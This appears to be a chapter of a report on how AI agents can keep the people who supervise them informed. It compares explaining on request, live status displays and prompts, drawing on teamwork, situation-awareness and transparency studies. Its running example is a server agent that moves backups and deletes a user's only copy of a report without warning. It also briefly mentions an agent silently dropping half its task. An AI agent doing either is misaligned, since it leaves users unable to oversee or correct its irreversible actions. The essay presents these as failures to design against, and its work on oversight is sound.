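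### The measure can decide the verdict

The theories do best when researchers measure what people like or find convincing. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which of the two friends they would prefer, only three chose the one who gives advice and defends it. However, the friends were imaginary. Miller also cites a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on a recommendation. These designs slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least.

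Trust is a poor proxy for decision quality. Winikoff's contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but the same increase could do harm if the system were faulty.

Being able to predict a system also doesn't guarantee better decisions, as the apartment experiments showed. Someone may know exactly how a two-feature model will value an apartment and still not notice that it doesn't account for a serious defect.

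Even when formats are judged only on decision quality, their ranking can depend on which errors are counted and how often the model is wrong. In the house-price experiment, people who saw the model's answer were the least likely to reject good advice and the most likely to accept bad advice. The design with evidence for every price scored best overall when the model was wrong half the time, but another design might score best with a more reliable model. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* criticises earlier research on checking for examining only over-reliance, since a format could pass such a test by making people reject nearly everything.

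The choice of automated judge matters too. A language model gave favourable ratings for overall quality to 83 per cent of the summaries written directly from agents' logs, while humans gave them to 22 per cent. A developer who used only the automated ratings would have thought these summaries nearly as good as those from the full method.

In most of the experiments, examining the explanation was also people's only task. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of recent studies, concludes that people's engagement matters for reliance but has drawbacks, and that research largely neglects realistic decisions. The server's user has other work to do, and may spend only a few seconds on an explanation that did well in an experiment.

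## Shared awareness during joint work

Most experiments on explanation formats end when a person has made a decision. But the server's user and the agent continue to share a disk afterwards, and what one does can change what the other should do next. Teamwork researchers call this joint activity. They focus more on how the parties keep each other informed during the work than on explaining a finished act.

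### What makes work joint

The idea comes largely from Herbert Clark, one of the two psychologists who described grounding. In *Using language* (1996), Clark defines a joint action as one that a group of people carries out in coordination with each other. If Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers had each done the steps of a waltz correctly in separate rooms, they would not have waltzed together. *Joint activities* (1996), a chapter of the same book, adds that people cannot do anything jointly without communicating, in the broadest sense of the word.

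Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended Clark's account of conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They count an activity as joint only if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end are working in parallel rather than jointly.

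By these criteria, a user who gives the server agent an order and comes back when it has finished is hardly engaged in joint activity with it. But other people's jobs start and stop while the agent works, and the user may learn something in the meantime that should change what the agent does next.

It is also debatable whether a machine can intend to work with anyone. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, argued that true collaboration requires having a project of one's own, and preferred to call software agents "assistants". Klein and colleagues sympathised with this view but kept the language of teamwork because they thought it could help designers avoid unpleasant surprises.

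The ten rules for machine teammates that Mueller and colleagues reproduce come from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*. The rules build on four conditions for joint activity among people:

| Condition | What it asks of the server agent |
|---|---|
| An agreement to work together | It accepts a slower clean-up to spare other people's jobs, and tells the user if it can't finish |
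| Mutual predictability | It announces that it will move the backups, and expects the colleague's nightly job to start at six |
| Mutual directability | The user can stop or redirect it halfway, and it can ask the user to postpone a job |
| Common ground | It and the user keep track of which files are in use, and correct each other's mistakes about them |

People seldom state the agreement, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. In their example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. If Alice has agreed to this, she will drive more slowly, avoid complicated short cuts and tell him before she goes off alone. But if someone else made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure she agreed, he may see her turn into side streets, decide she is lost and stop following. The worst failures occur when one party has dropped out and the other still thinks the agreement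 holds, as when an agent gives up on half its task without telling its user.

An agent that adapts to each user's habits may be more useful but less predictable. Klein and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's behaviour with policies, which are rules enforced by a separate program so that a faulty agent cannot exempt itself. For example, an administrator could forbid the server agent to delete anything outside the temporary folder, and could change the rule later without changing the agent.

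Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name only two basic requirements for the machine. Users must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need.

### When silence looks like agreement

Klein and colleagues describe how common ground often fails. One party assumes that the other knows something. The other doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they should, so they don't ask. The first party then takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

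This happened when a speaker called Gary arranged for a colleague to repeat one of his talks in Vienna. He asked his assistant to send the colleague "the presentation", and she sent the slides. Gary used the word to include the handouts for an exercise too. The colleague didn't know these handouts existed, so he didn't ask for them. Gary discovered the problem by chance the day before the trip.

The user who lost the unfinished report made a similar mistake. The agent never asked which files people still needed, and the user took its silence to mean that it knew.

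Sending more messages does not necessarily prevent this. In Clark's account, the recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive its content, understand it and act on it. If the agent posts "Moving the backups at four" and the user replies "Wait until five", the agent can safely infer that the user has read its message. If the agent hears nothing, it knows only that it sent the message. During one Army exercise, a brigade commander saw an important event appear on a large shared display. He still radioed a member of his staff to point it out, because he could not tell from the display whether that person had noticed.

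A flight-simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods shows how serious the effects of a missing signal can be. A pilot programs the altitude limits for an approach to one runway, then receives an instruction to use another. A human colleague would know that the limits still apply. The flight software deletes them when the pilot enters the new runway, and the only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 did so too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

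Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may correct for it until it nears its limit, and the crew then has to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. A human pilot would probably have mentioned the growing effort. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues argue that such alarms tend to come too early or too late. When a signal is useful depends on the situation. If the server agent has to retry every copy three times, the user may want to know, even though each copy eventually succeeds.

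The listener's situation also matters. Before interrupting a colleague, controllers at NASA's mission control listened in on that person's voice channel to judge whether they were too busy. The server agent may have no similar way to tell whether its user is busy with something more urgent.

### Situation awareness and agent transparency

A good signal should add to the user's situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined this term in 1988 as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting how they will develop in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her wording.

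Jessie Chen and her colleagues turned these three levels into a model of agent transparency, which specifies what an agent should display to support them. At the first level, the agent shows its goals and actions, and at the second, its reasoning. At the third, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, it adds the outcomes it predicts, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about these predictions.

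| Level | What the server's user grasps | What the agent could display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceiving: the disk is nearly full and a copy is running | "Freeing 200 GB. Now copying the old project's backups." |
| 2 | Comprehending: the copy will make room without stopping anyone's job | "A job is using the temporary files, so I am leaving them alone." |
| 3 | Projecting: there will be room before the nightly job starts | "I expect to finish by five, but the cheaper storage is slow today, so it could be six." |

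The second message is an explanation and addresses the user's foil, but it arrives while the user can still object. Endsley uses timing to separate support for situation awareness from explanation. In a summary of her talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, she recommends displays of the present and near future for situation awareness, and describes explainable AI as concerned mainly with the past and with helping people build mental models. Her article *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) also distinguishes awareness of the task, of the agent and of the teamwork. On the server, these might mean knowing how full the disk is, whether the agent is coping, and who is responsible for checking the copies.

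Situation awareness concerns what is happening now, while a mental model concerns how a system works in general. A user who knows that the agent deletes temporary files once no job is using them, but not that the job finished ten minutes ago, has a good mental model and poor awareness. Another user may see on the display that the job has finished but not realise that its files are about to be deleted, because predicting what comes next requires a mental model. Explaining how a system works may therefore improve a person's awareness when they use it later.

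### Displays for people who command several vehicles

Much of the research on Chen's model has involved military tasks. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer. An agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission, and the participant gave the orders. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare each person's performance, trust and workload across the levels.

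*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of two displays based on the model, one for infantry working with a ground robot and another for managing a team of robotic vehicles through an agent. As transparency increased, the human–agent teams performed better overall, and people matched their trust more closely to what the agent deserved.

In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) conclude from operators' own ratings that the benefits of transparency need not come with a higher workload, even though it puts more information on the screen. When the display also included the agent's uncertainty, trust did not rise further. This is not necessarily a fault, since a person who learns that an agent is unsure has little reason to trust it more.

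Two other experiments looked at complacency, which roughly means accepting an agent's advice without checking it. In the first, access to the agent's reasoning made operators less complacent, but further information that created ambiguity encouraged complacency and reduced performance. In the second, access to the reasoning had little effect. Whether displaying extra information helps seems to depend on its content and on what the operator already knows.

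Mercado and colleagues' agent only recommended plans, so the operator had to read something before giving each order. The server agent acts without waiting for its user, who might understand a display perfectly but look at it too late.

### A robot that explains itself while it works

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues paired a person with a simulated robot in the computer game Minecraft to build a house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The robot gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build. They passed items to each other through a shared chest.

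The person could always see the game from the robot's point of view. In some conditions, the robot also displayed either a short phrase about its current decisions or small decision trees that showed how it made them, with the active branches highlighted.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each condition. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them with factual questions about what was happening, how the robot made decisions and what it would do next. This is a standard test of situation awareness, in which the display goes blank so that people can't look up the answers.

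For the second study, the researchers recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of the game. Each built the house alone, then built it again with the robot under all three conditions. The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed 17 people as experts and 13 as novices. The table compares each display with no explanation:

| Measure | Short phrase | Decision trees |
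|---|---|---|
| Observers' perception of what was happening | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Observers' comprehension of the robot's decisions | Better | Better |
| Observers' prediction of its behaviour | No significant gain | Better |
| Novices' building time | Faster | No significant gain |

Novices were also significantly faster with the short phrase than with the trees. Experts were significantly slower when the robot explained itself than when it didn't. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own choice of action.

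The decision trees therefore gave observers the most awareness but didn't help anyone build faster. A builder has to look away from the wall to study a tree, which an observer has time to do. Experts and novices still rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations.

Paleja and colleagues suspect that experts lost more time reading the display than they gained from knowing the robot's plans. This may be partly because the researchers had adjusted the robot in a pilot study to be highly cooperative, so experts risked little by ignoring the display. The same display might have saved time if the robot had sometimes gathered the wrong stone.

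The difference between experts and novices also needs confirmation, because the groups were small and the researchers formed them only after seeing the building times. They measured awareness and speed in separate studies because the interruptions would have disturbed the builders, so they can't show that better awareness made the novices faster.

### Air traffic controllers and two agents

Experts may benefit more from a display that fits the way they already work. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), air traffic controllers watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct aircraft in a simulation. Hawk follows rules and plans no further than its next instruction, while Falcon optimises the plans for all the aircraft together.

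For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant, meaning those that limited where the selected one could safely and efficiently go. Controllers already think about traffic this way. The display also listed recent instructions to aircraft and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes.

The marks helped controllers diagnose a fault in Hawk. It had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. With only the instructions, they might have noticed something odd but not known which judgement was wrong.

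Hawk also baffled the controllers by continuing to give headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. They had this alternative in mind as a clear foil, but the display didn't show why Hawk had not chosen it. They therefore lacked a contrastive explanation, even though they were aware of the situation and could see what Hawk was doing.

Falcon's display contained more information because it showed what the agent intended to do with every flight. One controller saw advantages in this but found it "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues conclude that more complex agents need displays better suited to them.

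Seeing more of an agent's work could also reduce trust. One controller described a growing "negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to put an early plan in place for a pair of aircraft. The researchers point out that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if its work doesn't meet their professional standards. Lower trust was appropriate if the agent really was working badly.

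The controllers commented aloud as they watched, which is a good way to learn what experts notice and how they judge it. But having to comment may make people examine things they would otherwise pass over, and these controllers had no aircraft of their own to direct. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They don't report how many controllers took part, and they didn't compare results with and without the display or measure how quickly or accurately controllers found mistakes. A stronger test would give controllers their own traffic to handle, plant errors in the agent's instructions, and mark the relevant aircraft for only half of the group.

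## Explaining on request or keeping people aware: the arguments compared

Most people who hand work to an agent have something else to do, unlike the air traffic controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon, so designers must decide when the agent should take up their attention. The agent can wait until someone asks for an explanation, which research on explanation mostly favours, or keep people informed while it works, which research on teamwork mostly favours.

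### The case for waiting until someone asks

The argument for explaining on request draws on the theories of contrast, selection and conversation:

1. People look for an explanation when something surprises them.
2. Their question carries a foil, which shows what they expected instead.
3. Which causes are worth citing depends on what they already know, and the question gives evidence of that too.
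4. An explanation that comes before any question therefore has to guess both the foil and the gap in the person's knowledge, so it is likely to miss.

The question about the backups fits this argument well. One sentence about the running job was enough for the user, but would have been useless to the colleague who started it.

There is some evidence that surprise makes people look more closely. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was by adding up weights for single words. It could show the overall rating alone or also colour each word by its weight. In interviews, students started with a simple idea of how the program worked and examined that idea only when the display contradicted it. One was puzzled that a text with mostly green (positive) words got a slightly negative rating, then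 realised that "upset" counted for more than the others.

Surprise is one reason people consult such details. In a later experiment, Springer and Whittaker found that people were also more likely to consult them while still working out how the system operated. A new user may therefore want an explanation before anything has gone wrong.

A more serious problem with explaining only on request is that people don't ask about errors they haven't noticed. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people review tasks that an agent had carried out, such as screening job applicants. Participants watched a list of steps and the agent's current activity, then inspected the result. Every run contained an error, either in the agent's work or in its instructions. Even when asked directly whether the task had succeeded, participants judged correctly in only 7 of 23 sessions. One approved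 a run in which the agent had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. This participant had seen three applications and three rows in the final spreadsheet, assumed that all was well, and so would have had no reason to ask for an explanation outside an experiment.

Novices may also not know what to ask, as the Kosovo bus experiment suggested. Even experienced people can become novices when an agent does work that is unfamiliar to them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed a developer who usually had to trust the agent when it used a software library the developer didn't know. Explaining only on request helps least in such cases, because the person has no foil to ask about.

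The claim that unrequested explanations fail to address what people want to know is also too strong. In the experiment on choosing exercises, people learned at least as much when the program predicted their foil as when it waited to see their choice. An agent that has worked for many people could learn that most of them expect it to delete temporary files first, and address that expectation without being asked. It would be more likely to guess wrong with an unusual user or a new kind of task.

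### Putting the answer behind a button

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) included an on-request design in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of cases and explained its suggested replacements.

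Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to press a button to see the system's suggestion and explanation, make their own choice before seeing them, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove:

| Help | All meals | Meals the system got wrong |
|---|---|---|
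| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three designs, including the button | 57% | 27% |

When the system was wrong, the three designs more than tripled people's chances of choosing correctly, compared with showing everything immediately. But they still did much worse than people who had no help, and the designs made no significant difference across all meals.

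This is weak support for explaining on request. The figures combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from them what the button contributed. The button also hid the suggestion itself. An adviser can hold back its suggestion until someone wants it, but the server agent acts on its own decisions and has already moved the backups by the time anyone asks.

The benefits also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the system was wrong, the designs helped both groups find the ingredient to remove, but only those who enjoyed such work became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. If this applies to agents, explanations on request may most help people who would have thought hard anyway.

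### The case for keeping people aware

The opposing argument starts from what a person needs before they can ask a useful question:

1. To be surprised, a person must have expected something else.
2. Only someone who follows the work has the right expectation at each moment.
3. A frame that a person forms late rests on fewer observations.
4. In joint work, each party has to predict what the other will do next, and an answer after the event comes too late for that.

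If all this is true, an agent should keep people aware of its goal, progress and next steps.

Surprise requires an expectation, but a wrong expectation can work just as well as a correct one. The server's user noticed the missing backups because they were mistaken about what the agent would do. A vague expectation is more dangerous, because someone who expects only that the agent will "free some space" will accept almost any result.

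People can also form a precise expectation without following the work, by agreeing on a plan beforehand. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often drafted plans with their agents and later treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. This saves time as long as the agent keeps to the plan, but a developer who reads only the plan will miss any step that departs from it.

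Following the work does not guarantee the right expectation either. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants watched the agent's progress live and still missed most of the errors. When they could also open a diagram of the completed run, they judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 without the diagram. The diagram showed how the steps were connected and what each had received and produced. In one task, the agent should have filled three sheets of a spreadsheet, but the diagram had branches for only two.

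This result has limits. Participants saw the live display in both conditions, so the experiment shows that the diagram added something to the display, but not that the display was useless. Because every run contained an error, a participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score.

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that late frames rest on fewer observations. A person who arrives at the end can have the whole record, which is more than most people take in while watching. What they look at first, and whether they compare it with anything, may matter more. Participants who checked only the finished output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, perhaps because the output led them to a frame in which the task had succeeded. Those who compared sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23. More careful people may have done more comparing, so this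 difference can't establish what caused the better judgements.

People seem to lose understanding when they delegate. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent. However, the experiment shows what people lose by not doing the work themselves, and watching an agent might not prevent that loss.

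The need for prediction is the strongest part of the argument for keeping people aware, at least when an agent can do something irreversible. A good explanation afterwards can improve a user's mental model for next time, but it can't restore a deleted report if that was the only copy. But prediction is useful only if the person can act on it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that an agent did not get back on track when redirected midway, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Stopping the agent would be enough to save a file, but the rest of the run would be wasted.

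Continuous information also takes up attention. In their larger study, Springer and Whittaker analysed the responses of 74 people who had used both versions of the E-meter. Before trying them, participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 said they would use that version again and 37 chose the other. Thirteen people called the colours distracting or made similar complaints, although a standard questionnaire showed no difference in workload between the versions.

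Showing less created a different problem because it led some people to credit the program with an ability it didn't have. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain version thought it considered their writing as a whole, when both versions looked only at single words.

A detailed display can produce false confidence too, especially when people only glance at it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it was easy to check whether an agent's actions matched its stated reasons, and took a match as a sign that the agent had done the right thing. But an action can match the stated reasons even when those reasons are bad or did not produce the action.

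### How people supervise agents at work

People who use coding agents seem to review the agent's work mostly after it is finished. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and distinguished four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work. When they did, they tended to skim the log or rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

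Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study discussed reviewing more than any other kind of oversight, and they used shortcuts for it too. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others glanced at summaries, or felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. The researchers conclude that oversight relies on practical shortcuts like these rather than on complete awareness.

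These habits don't show that continuous awareness is unnecessary. The developers may have seen little need to watch their agents because the tasks they assigned were fairly small, finished quickly and were easy to review. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews also didn't measure how many errors the developers missed by working this way.

Some people who work with agents want something between constant updates and silence. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting how much coding agents do alone, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worries among the 21 were subtle errors that pass review (13 people) and losing their understanding of the code (12). Notices about unexpected events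 might help with the errors, but users need more regular contact to keep understanding the code. Similarly, *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers let agents handle routine monitoring and alert the developers when needed, but the developers kept some of the supervision for themselves to understand the work.

Builders of agents disagree about when they need to see what an agent is doing. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. One wanted to see at every moment what an agent knew, because a mistake could enter at any point. Another said that developers usually think about transparency only when something goes wrong, and wanted a log to reconstruct what had happened.

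The "catch-22" in the title comes from a builder who thought that transparency was essential for trust but that customers first had to be convinced the system worked at all. If so, companies may add the means to explain a system only after people depend on it. Naik and colleagues recommend providing some information from the start and allowing investigation afterwards. The practical reason is that an agent can't produce a reliable record of a run on request if nothing logged it at the time.

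Neither approach scales well without a way to choose what deserves attention. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Suppose one engineer supervises 50 agents, and each posts a short update every ten minutes. The engineer then receives an update every 12 seconds on average. If the agents instead wait for questions, the engineer has to guess which of the 50 to ask.

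### What the theories imply about timing

The theories support different moments for giving information, and each leaves something open:

| Theory | What it supports | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Answering once the foil is known | What to tell someone who has no question |
| Selection | Short answers that mention what was abnormal | When to mention constant conditions, such as wide permissions |
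| Conversation | Fitting information to the listener, whoever speaks first | How to reach a listener who is busy or absent |
| Reason explanations | Stating goals and beliefs, which can help people predict | Whether to state them before or after the action |
| Legible behaviour | Making the goal clear early in the action | Actions that nobody watches |
| Sensemaking | Showing observations that don't fit, without a ready-made story | How many of them a person has time for |
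| Mental models | Teaching general rules beforehand and correcting them after a surprise | What the agent is doing right now |
| Joint activity | Signalling status and intentions during the work, at low cost | Which causes to cite when someone asks why |

None of the theories specifies how valuable a minute of the user's attention is. A designer needs to know this to decide whether the agent should interrupt, and the answer depends on the user's other work and on how much damage the agent could do.

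### Combining the two

One compromise is to let people control how much they see. Springer and Whittaker proposed this after a student pressed a button to see the coloured words and wanted to press it again for more. In their design, the E-meter would first show only a rating. Each request would add detail, first a sentence about how the program works, then the few words that mattered most.

They did not test this, but a later study of explanations about a system's training data, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives it some support. People who received a detailed explanation in stages took in more of it than others, and reported about as much mental effort as people who read a summary. Those who received all the detail at once did not consistently criticise the system better than people who read a summary. People liked summaries because they were easy, but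 summaries didn't make them better at evaluating the system.

Part of Springer and Whittaker's reasoning does not suit agents. They suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback at first, partly because it hides possible errors and lets people form a working idea of the system. Hiding errors may be harmless in a program that rates the mood of a text, but a person who supervises an agent needs to know about possible errors early. The first layer of explanation should therefore leave out detail but still show where the agent may be wrong.

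For an agent, a fuller combination would have three parts. A standing display shows its goal, progress and next step. The agent sends a prompt when it expects to surprise someone. If the person asks why, it gives a contrastive answer. This is how the two incidents on the server might go under each approach:

| Design | The backups | The unfinished report |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on request only | The user finds the backups gone, asks, and gets a good answer | Nobody asks until the only copy is gone |
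| Every step shown live | The move appears among dozens of harmless steps | So does the deletion |
| Standing display | "Next: move the old backups" lets anyone who looks object in time | "Next: delete idle temporary files" sounds harmless |
| Prompt before a surprise | The agent tells the user before it moves them | The agent sends nothing, because it expects no surprise |
| All three | The user knows beforehand and can ask why | The report may still be lost |

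The prompt fails in the second incident because the agent considers only how likely the user is to be surprised. A better rule would also count what silence could cost, by adapting the earlier test of whether an answer is worth checking. The agent should speak up when q × L > c, where q is the probability that silence will lead to a loss, L is again the size of the loss, and c is the cost of interrupting. Suppose an interruption costs one minute:

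| Planned step | q | L | Expected loss from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | .05 | 2 minutes of confusion | 0.1 minutes |
| Move the backups | .80 | 20 minutes of searching | 16 minutes |
| Delete a file that no job is using | .002 | 10 hours of lost work | 1.2 minutes |

By this rule, the agent should mention the deletion even though it will almost certainly surprise nobody. But the margin is small. If the agent thought the chance of a loss was one in 5,000 instead of one in 500, the expected loss would fall to 0.12 minutes, and it would delete the report without telling anyone. The agent's estimate of q depends on what it thinks people need, which is what it got wrong. For irreversible steps, a fixed policy enforced by a separate program is therefore safer than the agent's own judgement. The policy could require the agent to ask before deleting the only copy of a file.

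Each interruption also does more harm when a supervisor oversees more agents. If 50 agents each send one prompt an hour, their supervisor gets nearly one a minute and will probably start to approve them without reading them. The threshold for interrupting has to rise with the number of agents, or someone has to combine their prompts into one list.

The standing display can also improve the answers people get on request. If it said "Next: move the old backups" and the user opened it before the move, a user who later asks "why?" is less likely to mean "what happened to the backups?" and more likely to be asking why the agent moved them rather than the temporary files. The agent can draw this inference only if it has some sign that the user read the message.

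None of these studies tested all three parts together. The display in the table would not have prevented the report from being deleted. The agent labels a file "idle" when no job is using it, but a user who thinks the agent can tell which files people still need will take "idle" to mean "no longer needed" and see no reason to object. A more useful message would be "Next: delete 14 temporary files, including one changed today that has no other copy." It takes a few seconds longer to read, but it gives the user a fact that conflicts with their understanding of the agent before the file is deleted.
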